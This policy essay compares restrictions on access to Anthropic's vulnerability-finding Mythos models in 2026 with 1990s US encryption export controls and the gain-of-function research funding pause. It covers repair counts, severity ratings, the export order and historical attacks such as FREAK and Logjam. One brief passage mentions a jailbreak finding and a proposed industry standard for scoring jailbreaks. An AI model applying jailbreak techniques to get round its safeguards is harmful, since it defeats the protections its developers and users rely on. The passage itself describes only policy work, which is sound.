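The number of repairs was still low around the end of August, when Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity counts 202 repaired flaws among 26,153 findings of every severity. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures, but even 421 is only 1.6% of the findings. Anthropic had not yet reported about nine in ten of the findings to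 a maintainer, because people have to check each one first.

Garrity also found that Claude overrated the flaws' severity. Of the flaws both rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If partners overrated their flaws to the same degree, their count of 10,000 serious flaws would fall to about 5,600 (10,000 × 51.3 ÷ 91.5), which is still a large number. But partners may have rated theirs more carefully.

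By October, Anthropic wanted to move faster, and it announced free scans for open-source projects and on-site engineers for critical infrastructure. It also conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had some reason to stress the danger because it was launching a new security programme, but the admission fits Garrity's figures.

### Did defenders need exclusive access?

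A company needs a good model to find flaws in its own code, but it doesn't need exclusive access to one. Exclusivity helps only by keeping attackers from using the same model while the company fixes those flaws. How much harm this prevented is unknown.

Exclusive access to Mythos seems to explain only part of the progress on Firefox security. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with about 30 in a typical month before. Anthropic credits Mythos Preview with 271 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. If all 271 were among April's 423, the remaining 152 were still about five times the usual monthly number. Mozilla's improved techniques probably helped with both the 271 and the rest.

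Businesses also used Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Claude Security launched. That total is not directly comparable with the 75 serious open-source repairs. Businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers, and Anthropic does not say how many of the 2,100 flaws were serious.

Schneier goes further and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's two Firefox results make this hard to accept entirely, though they did not come from a controlled test. Anthropic says many public models can find large numbers of flaws but miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at turning flaws into attacks. In one test, Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an attack on an already public Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*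 (2026). Withholding Mythos therefore mainly protected people who had not yet installed an available update and owners of software whose flaws only a very strong model could exploit.

This protection did not last long. On June 26, 80 days after Glasswing began, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting flaws, while producing a third as much output. Anthropic had predicted on June 2 that many other companies would have comparable models in 6 to 12 months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that AISI later found comparable to Mythos 5, came out five months after that prediction. Two months before Kimi's release, Anthropic still had not reported most of the flaws it had found in open-source software.

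The first partners had a lot to repair, so they may have needed those months without competition from attackers. But open-source maintainers had too few people to check reports and write fixes, and a longer period of exclusivity would have helped them only if they also had more staff or better tools. Many Glasswing partners used Mythos both to find flaws and to write fixes, while volunteers who received only a bug report had to do more of the work themselves.

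### Who had to wait

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Its 200 or so partners were at most 0.2% of that number. The company chose them itself, based on how many people an attack on each organisation could affect. It published this broad criterion, which favours large organisations.

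Small open-source projects received Anthropic's reports in the spring, but Anthropic announced its larger offers of help later, with a $35 million fund for open-source security in August and the free scans in October. Garrity cites the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used open-source project curl. Maintainers had to spend time on all five flaws that Mythos reported there, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

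Other countries lost more in June. The order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the new models, interrupting an allied government's safety work. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened allies' cyber capabilities. The June 26 exemption covered US organisations, and after the order ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos.

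European officials complained about depending on decisions in Washington, and some European lawmakers called the US power to shut off access a "kill switch". They concluded that the EU needed its own AI. Semafor reports that the US government thought Anthropic had given Mythos to foreign organisations too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Ending that company's access would have addressed the concern without cutting off Britain.

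### Was the order political?

Anthropic and the administration were already in court over the Pentagon's February blacklisting of the company when the order arrived. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the blacklisting retaliation, that a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of it in March, and that the government appealed. Lutnick then singled out Anthropic without publishing his reasons, although other companies' models could reportedly find the same flaws. Just Security notes that this led some people to suspect deliberate targeting.

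The Commerce Department's threat to prosecute Anthropic also made the order look hostile, though the warning may have been routine because breaking export law can be a crime for any company. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* cites a Bloomberg report on the letter for the threat.

Other facts fit a political motive less well. The complaint came from Amazon, which makes money selling Claude, and Semafor reports that other companies raised concerns too. The order damaged the government's own work by cutting off the National Security Agency, which was using Mythos. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 within two weeks. The restrictions ended after 18 days, and the terms Reuters reported include no concession on the military uses that had started the dispute with the Pentagon. Officials using the order to win that dispute would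 probably have demanded one.

Officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently, but the timing of the two releases makes this weaker evidence of bias. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6 and could delay it on request, whereas Anthropic was already selling Fable. Even so, officials could have asked Anthropic to pause Fable before ordering it to, and Anthropic's account mentions no such request.

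Most of these facts fit a genuine but hasty security decision better than a plan to punish Anthropic, though the earlier quarrel may have made officials less willing to give the company time. Personal relations also seem to have mattered, since Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei stayed in the background during the talks and that this reduced friction. Published criteria would have let outsiders check whether Lutnick treated Anthropic as he would have treated another company.

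### The first order fell on a leader

The order restricted Anthropic, an incumbent most recently valued at more than $900 billion that had confidentially filed to go public a few weeks earlier. Critics of restriction usually expect it to protect incumbents, but Anthropic's rivals could still sell their existing models during the shutdown, so the order did not shield Anthropic from competition.

The same letter would probably have hurt a smaller developer more. Anthropic held daily talks with the government, sent a co-founder to meet the Commerce Secretary, and could offer staff and computing capacity as part of the settlement. It also had other models to sell in the meantime. A start-up with a single model might have run out of money before it reached an agreement.

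Anthropic is drafting a common standard for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. They propose to score each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could use it in a real attack and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right. A government that adopted the standard would rely on rules written largely by incumbents, but those rules would give a newcomer grounds to challenge an order like the one Anthropic received.

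## What did the encryption export controls of the 1990s achieve, and who gained?

The US government had used export law against software long before it took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. Until January 2000 it restricted exports of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The controls probably delayed the everyday use of strong encryption by some years, but they did not stop major foreign governments or determined individuals from getting it.

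### Encryption as a munition

In the years after the Second World War almost all encryption was military, so US officials classed it with weapons. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes how officials kept it there long after banks and computer companies needed it too. Whitfield Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. He and Susan Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that wanted to export freely, and they wrote openly that their work had produced "an improved environment for Sun development and Sun marketing".

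The State Department licensed munitions exports, usually one customer at a time, and took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The Commerce Department handled ordinary dual-use goods under milder rules. A National Research Council committee with members from law, intelligence and computer science compared the two systems in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

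| | Munitions List (State Department) | Commerce Control List |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Broad, such as the national interest | Specific, such as likely diversion to a banned country |
| Must officials consider whether foreign companies sell an equivalent? | No | Yes |
| Can a judge review the decision? | No | Yes |

Companies could sell encryption of any strength inside the United States, but the State Department exempted only some exports from the munitions rules. Mass-market software qualified if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Products made only for banking could use keys of any length. So could products that only check a user's identity, because these hide nothing from an eavesdropper. The department also let banks and US-controlled companies use strong encryption internally, a practice it had never written into its regulations.

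### What key length means

A key is a string of ones and zeros, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number an attacker may have to try. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take this long:

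| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | About 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 340 trillion trillion trillion | About 13 trillion trillion years |

A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key (2¹⁶). That was far too many for the student to try, but a government that bought a thousand of the same computers for $83 million could have tried them all in under three years. No one could have tried every possible 128-bit key. These figures apply to keys that an attacker can find only by guessing. The public keys that computers use to set up a secret connection must be much longer, because there are mathematical shortcuts for breaking them. The export rules limited public keys to 512 bits.

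The 40-bit limit came from a 1992 deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and industry. The National Research Council's committee found no analysis behind the number and thought it was probably a political compromise. Diffie and Landau doubt that either side was happy with it. An ordinary personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month, too short a time to protect a company's product plans or staff records.

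The 40-bit limit also caused problems for the NSA. Its equipment had only a fraction of a second to identify which intercepted messages were worth recording. When few people use encryption, encrypted messages stand out, so an agency can record them and work on them later. If even a few percent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit keys, the NSA could easily have broken any one message but would have had far too many to break them all. The agency therefore had reason to care how many people used encryption as well as how strong it was.

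### Zimmermann and PGP

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which used much longer keys than the export rules allowed. He warned users not to take it abroad, but someone posted it to an internet discussion group that people in any country could read. In 1993 Zimmermann learned he was the target of a criminal investigation. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why.

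The National Research Council's committee thought PGP's growing popularity was what worried the government. A couple of copies abroad would not have harmed US intelligence, but 20 million might have. The number of users was not a criterion in the regulations, so officials had only the general ban on unlicensed exports to use against Phil Zimmermann, PGP's creator.

The rules also treated printed code differently from electronic code. When an engineer, Philip Karn, asked for permission to export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which contained working encryption code, the State Department allowed the book but not a floppy disk with the same code. The committee partly defended this distinction on the grounds that typing in the code adds an obstacle and a chance of error, but it also wrote that the rules appeared "manifestly ridiculous" when pushed to an extreme. MIT Press also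 published PGP's entire code as a book, in a typeface that computers could scan easily, and the government did not challenge it.

### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the government tried offering strong encryption to which it would hold a spare key, an arrangement called key escrow. Its Clipper chip used 80-bit keys, which gave outsiders almost 17 million times as many keys to try as the existing 56-bit federal standard did. Two federal agencies would each keep half of the information needed to unlock a chip, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. The government adopted Clipper as a standard, but Diffie and Landau report that few people bought it.

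The administration then used export licences to encourage something similar. In 1995 it proposed to relax the rules for 64-bit software if the keys were held in escrow. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, in late 1996 the administration moved licensing of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department and allowed exports of 56-bit products if the maker submitted a plan for products with key recovery, another form of access to a spare key. The move to Commerce changed less than it seemed to, because the State Department's licensing staff moved too and the Justice Department joined the process.

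Key recovery also gave foreign competitors an argument against buying American products. In 1998 a Commerce Department advisory committee that included industry members complained that European governments and companies were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door.

### Bernstein, Junger and the end of the controls

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in February 1995 because he wanted to publish an encryption program and discuss it at open meetings without a licence. In April 1996 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case and held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. A judge in Washington had dismissed a similar case of Karn's three weeks earlier.

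In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained Bernstein's speech. The court later withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules first. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had sued for the right to post encryption programs on his website. In April 2000 a different appeals court agreed with him that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the rules were lawful. The two cases made the controls legally risky to defend, but neither produced a final judgment striking them down.

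Congress didn't end the controls either. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that an encryption bill won approval from the Senate Commerce Committee in 1999 but went no further. The administration announced on September 16, 1999, four months after the Bernstein ruling, that it would relax the controls, and it published the new rules on January 14, 2000.

Diffie and Landau attribute the relaxation of the controls mainly to commercial pressure, which grew as more business moved onto the web. Court cases may have affected the timing, but the government had been loosening the rules in stages since 1983, well before either lawsuit. Some controls remained. The Commerce Department's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* lists a review of products before sale, reports after export, and licensing that let officials examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments,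 armies and countries of concern. Diffie and Landau later argued in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the attacks of 2001 did not reverse the relaxation.

### Did the controls contain strong encryption?

Officials were trying to delay the spread of strong encryption. Senior intelligence officials accepted that interception would eventually become harder whatever they did. A fair test of the policy is therefore whether people whose messages the NSA wanted to read began using strong encryption later than they otherwise would have. The existence of foreign encryption products doesn't prove that the policy failed.

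The National Research Council concluded that the controls slowed the use of encryption, for reasons specific to the software market at the time. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and the controls clearly limited what they sold abroad. Few foreign companies built encryption into everyday software such as word processors or email, and a government study in January 1996 found no foreign general-purpose software that included it. Opponents of the controls also thought they were effective. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* called them the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption.

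The best-known evidence on the other side is a George Washington University survey, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999). It found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, led by Britain, Germany and Canada. An earlier survey had found 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey, and two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, an American security company.

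The count of 805 products is correct, but it is a weaker measure of the availability of strong encryption than people often assume, because it includes many products with 56-bit keys. The researchers identified only 167 (21%) with stronger methods, though they may have missed some. Some of the increase since the earlier survey may reflect better searching. For example, five of the added products were from a Mexican company founded in 1996 and may have been on sale before that survey.

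A long list of products can also include poor ones. The National Research Council's committee read the brochures and manuals of several foreign products and found obvious weaknesses. One British program accepted keys as short as one character, though it recommended at least six. It allowed only letters and digits and ignored capitalization, so a six-character key had about 2.2 billion possible values (36⁶), about 500 times fewer than the 40-bit keys Americans could export freely. However, the committee had no reason to think that American stand-alone products were better on average, and Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be comparable in quality.

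Major powers built their own encryption, which the committee described as practically unbreakable. Hostile governments could also illegally make any number of copies of American software from one smuggled disk. Hundreds of thousands of individuals probably had the skill to download a program like PGP. The controls were more effective against people and smaller organisations that used whatever encryption came with their software. Their messages were useful to an agency that collected traffic in bulk, though how much intelligence the delay produced is secret.

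It is also hard to say how much of the delay the controls caused. Few Americans encrypted their messages, although they could legally buy encryption of any strength, which suggests that most people weren't interested. The same lack of interest may explain the low use of encryption abroad that supporters of the controls pointed to. The comparison is imperfect because the export rules also weakened many products sold in the United States.

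The slow spread of encryption after 2000 suggests that low demand was a large part of the explanation. If the controls had been the main obstacle, encryption should have spread quickly once they ended. But *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that in March 2015 only about 539,000 of the million most popular web domains offered encrypted connections. Diffie and Landau mention two other obstacles, the difficulty of adding encryption to existing systems and the high initial cost of something that brings little benefit until nearly everyone uses it.

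The controls failed to keep strong encryption from capable states and determined individuals. They probably did delay its spread in ordinary software, which was what intelligence officials most needed, but perhaps by only a few years. That delay may also have given the NSA time to develop other methods. Adrian and colleagues found that leaked documents about the NSA's later attacks on private networks were consistent with the agency having broken a widely used encryption method with 1,024-bit keys.

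### What American companies lost

Trade associations published large estimates of the cost to American companies, but they counted very different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $160 million in 1993 | Known losses in a survey | National Computer Security Association, cited by the Software Publishers Association |
| $6 billion to $9 billion in 1993 | Revenue "at risk" | Business Software Alliance |
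| $3 billion to $6 billion a year by 2000 | Possible lost sales of encryption products | Computer Systems Policy Project |
| $30 billion to $60 billion by 2000 | Possible lost sales of related computer systems | Computer Systems Policy Project |
| At least a few hundred million dollars a year | Size of the affected market, not losses | National Research Council |

The groups behind the larger figures represented companies that wanted to export. The known losses of $160 million were less than 0.1% of the American industry's revenue of about $193 billion, while the Business Software Alliance's figure was 3% to 5%. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, and thought estimates this uncertain were of little use for deciding policy.

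The losses are hard to estimate, largely because it is unclear what counts as a lost sale. A foreign customer who expected trouble with the licence might never ask an American company for a price, and nobody would record that loss. A trade association might also wrongly count customers who didn't ask because they thought the product too expensive. The value of each lost sale is also debatable. People bought Lotus Notes, a program for sharing work within a company, for its collaboration features, but it would not have sold without encryption. If a foreign company decided against a $1 million order because the encryption was weak, Lotus lost the whole $1 million, not just the value of the encryption.

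Small companies suffered more than these totals suggest. Large ones had lawyers and experience with export licences, and the committee thought small ones were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether. Applicants could not appeal, and officials sometimes had secret reasons for refusing. The government pointed out that it approved nearly all applications and took only days or weeks to decide. But companies said they didn't apply when officials had informally told them to expect a refusal, and that most of the delay came in negotiations before the formal application.

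Several companies would criticise the system only in confidence because they feared that officials would treat their next application less favourably. Some companies that did business with the Defense Department were also reluctant to criticise key escrow openly. The committee therefore warned against taking a lack of public complaints as support for the policy.

### Who gained sales

Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, is the clearest example of a foreign company that benefited. It sold banks stronger encryption than exported Netscape or Microsoft browsers offered. The Commerce Department's advisers reported in 1998 that it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software, and had expanded into other online commerce. Encryption brought in at most 10% of its revenue, so Brokat had used its advantage in security to win a much larger business.

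The export rules created demand for a product from Baltimore Technologies, a company based in Britain and Ireland, that sent web traffic through its own 128-bit encryption when a customer's browser was limited to 40 bits. Hoffman and colleagues also found foreign companies advertising that American products meant red tape and weak encryption.

Thawte, a South African company that sold the certificates websites use to prove their identity, is sometimes named as another winner. The case that the controls helped it is weaker, because the rules exempted products that only check identity. Hoffman and colleagues leave it out of the nine foreign competitors they describe in detail. They chose those nine as examples of successful companies, and some might have grown quickly during the internet boom even without the controls.

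Lewis argues in *H200* that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the controls ended, and that the Americans then became dominant. He gives no figures, and the government's January 1996 study found the American industry still dominant worldwide. The documented foreign gains are mostly in specialised security products. But if Lewis is right about what happened after 2000, the controls did not give foreign companies a lasting advantage.

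A few American companies profited from the details of the rules. Mass-market software qualified for the automatic 40-bit exemption only if it used one of two encryption methods, both owned by RSA Data Security, a party to the 1992 deal. Any company that wanted the exemption therefore had to buy a licence from RSA. RSA still looked for ways around the controls. It later announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund Chinese scientists to write encryption software, which might have been stronger than what RSA could freely export.

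### Strong encryption for banks

The government exempted banks because it wanted to protect the world's financial system and because banks were then the main customers for encryption. From 1997, exported browsers could also switch to 128-bit encryption when they connected to an approved bank. The bank needed a special certificate from the American company VeriSign. A customer in Paris could then check a bank balance with 128-bit encryption, but had only 40-bit encryption when using the same browser to send a medical question to a doctor's website.

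The National Research Council had already warned that treating banks differently from everyone else would be hard to defend. Shops, manufacturers and their customers needed much the same security as banks once they were sending payment details over the internet.

The munitions rules treated encryption exports like weapons sales, so even banks could not count on a licence. The State Department delayed one American bank's export of encryption to its own branch in China because of that country's human rights record, and the contract went to a Swiss company.

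### Lotus and the government's 24 bits

By the mid-1990s foreign customers had lost confidence in 40-bit encryption. In January 1996 Lotus began selling an international edition of Notes with 64-bit keys, a compromise that made the program more secure against everyone except the US government. A mailing-list message from that month, *Re: Lotus Notes* (1996), reproduces the company's description of how the compromise worked.

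1. For each piece of data, Notes chose a random 64-bit key.
2. It encrypted 24 of those 64 bits with a public key that the US government had supplied.
3. It attached the result to the encrypted data.
4. The government could unlock those 24 bits with its matching private key, and had to guess only the other 40.

The student's computer would have needed about 700,000 years to try every 64-bit key, but 15 days with the government's private key. The North American edition had no feature that let the government shorten the search this way.

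Lotus was open about the arrangement and said it still opposed the export rules. Its foreign customers got much better protection against criminals and commercial rivals than 40-bit keys gave them. But a foreign ministry that used Notes had to trust the US government not to read its messages. Lotus later could not say which American authorities held the key or what rules they followed. A few large software companies supplied much of the world, so the government could reach users in many countries by negotiating with one of them.

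Licensing also gave the government technical knowledge. Companies that wanted to export showed officials how their products worked, sometimes down to the source code, and often changed the design to get approval. The National Research Council called this monitoring and influence the second main purpose of the controls. It warned that the government would lose both if foreign companies took over the market, since they had no reason to show US officials their code.

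### Weaker software at home

The controls affected Americans too, although the law let them use any encryption they liked. Most software companies made about half of their sales abroad, and two versions of a product cost more to market and support than one, so many companies sold everyone the weaker version. In 1996 Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption. American users could replace it, but the committee expected that many would not. Netscape sold Americans a boxed browser with 128-bit keys, but far more of them used the free download, which had weaker encryption because foreigners could download it too.

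Diffie and Landau think the government came to value this effect on the home market at least as much as the effect abroad. In the 1970s the NSA had failed to get legal control over research in cryptography, and Congress never limited domestic use. Export controls achieved part of the same result without a law restricting either. The FBI told the National Research Council that the controls may well have slowed sales of encryption in the United States. This supports the claim that the effect existed, but doesn't prove that officials intended it.

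The rules also interfered with security unrelated to secrecy. Kerberos, which checks users' identities, contained a small amount of encryption code. Most websites that offered Kerberos removed all of that code to avoid breaking export law, which made it harder to use Kerberos for checking identities.

### FREAK and Logjam

Support for weak encryption outlasted the rules that had required it. Web software in the 1990s had to support both strong encryption and a weaker "export-grade" kind so that American and foreign computers could communicate. Many website operators never switched off the weaker option.

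In March 2015 researchers in France announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept traffic between a browser and a website could ask the site for an export-grade connection, and a bug made many browsers accept the weak 512-bit key the site sent back. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that breaking such a key on the NSA's website cost about $100. Servers usually kept the same weak key until they were restarted, so breaking it once could expose many users' connections.

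Logjam, announced two months later, used a flaw in the design of the web's encryption protocol, so it worked even on browsers without that bug. It attacked a different way of setting up a connection, in which the two computers use a large prime number to agree on a secret. More than 92% of the vulnerable sites used one of two 512-bit primes. Adrian and colleagues spent a week on calculations for each prime, and could then break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

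Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) measured how many servers were open to FREAK, and Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) did the same for Logjam.

| Servers accepting export-grade encryption | FREAK, March 2015 | Logjam, when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted sites among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| All encrypted sites with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% |
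| Mail servers | Not given | 14.8% |

The Logjam figure for popular domains amounts to about 45,000 websites that were vulnerable but not known to have been attacked. Logjam and FREAK both required an attacker to control the connection between the user and the site, and FREAK also required a vulnerable browser. Operators reacted quickly to FREAK, and the share of trusted sites at risk fell from 36.7% to 6.5% soon after the announcement. Threatpost later quoted a Logjam researcher as saying that about 1% of servers still supported the export-grade option that Logjam used.

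The export rules were not the only cause of these weaknesses. Browser makers introduced the bug behind FREAK, and website operators had 15 years to turn off an option that nobody needed. But without the rules, developers would have had much less reason to build the weak option.

### Firms, the state and citizens

The US government gained the most power, although it lost much of that power in 2000. While the controls lasted, it could decide which foreigners could get strong encryption, inspect products before they went abroad and press companies to redesign them. It did so largely without publishing its reasons or allowing appeals. But it could not make customers buy products they did not want, such as Clipper.

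There is little sign that the controls protected the leading American software companies from competition. Those companies campaigned against the controls and lost sales to foreign sellers, though probably fewer than they said. But within the United States, small companies were at a disadvantage to large ones because they found licences harder to obtain. RSA and VeriSign gained from exemptions, which suggests that the way a government writes exemptions can favour individual companies even when the restriction hurts their industry.

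Citizens had the least influence over the rules, and most never knew that their software was weaker than it needed to be. The few who challenged the controls took serious personal risks or gave up time for lawsuits. Zimmermann spent about three years under criminal investigation for writing a free program. Business travellers had to apply for a licence to take an encrypted laptop abroad. Everyone agreed that this requirement was pointless, and the administration promised in February 1994 to drop it, but took two years to do so.

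## What did the gain-of-function funding pause restrict, and who decided?

In October 2014, the US government stopped funding risky virus research. Unlike the encryption controls, under which companies and programmers risked prosecution, the pause only withdrew government money, so privately funded laboratories could carry on. It lasted just over three years and affected about 20 projects. Nobody seems to have measured whether the research stopped, moved elsewhere or became safer. There is better evidence about who decided what the rules covered.

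### The ferret experiments

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two research teams then found that altered forms of the virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use to model human influenza. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin and Tokyo. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both teams.

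Officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts, whether the journals should publish the results. The board had no legal power over the papers, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). It first recommended leaving out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it voted for publication, unanimously for one revised paper and 12 to 6 for the other, and the journals published both. Later restrictions could affect only future experiments, because the results of these two were already public.

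In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to a 60-day halt on work that would make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. The halt lasted a year, until the same researchers declared it over. Because it was voluntary, the people who wanted to do the experiments also decided when it was safe to resume.

In February 2013 NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), began requiring its own officials to approve such H5N1 projects before NIH could fund them. One of the seven conditions for approval, and the most important according to Epstein, was that the virus could arise in nature. If a virus would never arise naturally, studying it protects nobody, and the research becomes the main way it could cause an outbreak.

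### The pause of October 17, 2014

Accidents in government laboratories led to the pause, although none of them involved enhanced viruses. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that in June 2014 as many as 75 scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to anthrax, and that a few weeks later government employees found 16 forgotten vials of smallpox in storage. Government scientists also accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu sample with H5N1. If some of the country's best laboratories made such mistakes, an enhanced virus might also escape from one of them.

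One group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had quantified the risks and benefits. Another group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that laboratories could do the work safely and that nobody could calculate its benefits accurately because the results were often unexpected.

The White House and HHS announced the pause on October 17. It covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. The pause covered funding from every federal agency, so researchers could not avoid it by applying to a different one. Officials could only ask laboratories with other funding to stop voluntarily.

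*A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014), a briefing for Congress, gives the best early measure of the pause's size. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funded most of this research, sent letters to at least 14 institutions about 18 grants or contracts. That is equal to 1.8% of the number of grants NIAID issued in fiscal 2013 alone (1,008), and a smaller share of everything it was funding, because grants usually run for several years.

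The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security", so NIH judged the urgency of research it had chosen to fund. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said in December 2017 that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. MERS was still killing people in the Middle East, which probably made the urgency easier to show.

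### What the pause produced

The government hoped to replace the pause with a permanent policy in less than a year, but it took more than three. The National Academies held two international meetings, the contractor Gryphon Scientific delivered a risk-benefit study in April 2016, and the advisory board made its recommendations a month later.

The board proposed to stop listing particular viruses and instead require extra review for any experiment likely to produce a pathogen that could spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause severe disease. A list misses any danger that nobody has thought to add. But the new definition required someone to predict an experiment's result before it took place. Some researchers objected that if they could predict the results, they would not need to do the experiment. Epstein answers that a rule meant to prevent an accident has to apply before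 the result is known.

The White House adopted most of this advice in January 2017, and HHS issued its own framework that December, which ended the pause for its agencies. An application then went through these steps:

1. A researcher applied to an agency such as NIH for money.
2. The agency judged whether the work was likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen of this kind.
3. If so, a committee at HHS reviewed the proposal.
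4. The agency could fund the project only if the committee approved it.

Vaccine development and the surveillance of natural viruses were always exempt from review, although the board had wanted to exempt them only in most cases. The pause remained in force at every other department, because none wrote its own framework.

The committee at HHS had little to do. In seven years it received four proposals.

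| Submitted | Result |
|---|---|
| 2018 (two proposals held up by the pause) | Approved, with changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits |
| 2019 | Funded without the work on enhanced pathogens |
| 2024 | Rejected |

This surprised people who had helped to write the policy. It also fits badly with a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 63 of 361 respondents (17%) said their institutions conducted research that might generate such pathogens. Several respondents may have worked at the same place, but Epstein thinks the answers still point to dozens of institutions. Either the respondents misunderstood the definition, in which case even specialists could not tell what the policy covered, or most of the research it was written for was escaping review.

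### From review to prohibition

The politics changed because COVID-19 first appeared in Wuhan, where NIH had funded coronavirus research, and nobody has established whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. Congress ordered a review of the rules in 2022, and the White House published a new policy in May 2024. The new policy covered more studies than the previous rules but fewer than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

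Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the 2024 policy an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but disliked how little the public would learn about the research under review. Epstein criticizes the policy for dropping the rule against making a pathogen that would be unlikely to cause a pandemic if nobody created it.

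The policy never took effect. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new one with a broader definition of "dangerous gain-of-function research", and told agencies to suspend such work in the meantime. NIH suspended 40 projects in July. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that the list included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, but almost none on viruses. About half the projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

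The final policy was due in September 2025 and came out more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for research that aims to produce, or has a "substantial risk" of producing, any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. They include making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and bringing back an extinct one. Serious harm includes human disease and damage to farming, trade or the environment.

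| | 2014 pause | 2017 HHS framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Influenza, SARS and MERS | Any pathogen likely to cause a pandemic once enhanced | Any biological agent that could seriously harm society |
| Effect | Stops funding, with exemptions | Requires review before funding | Bans funding for dangerous work and requires review of borderline work |
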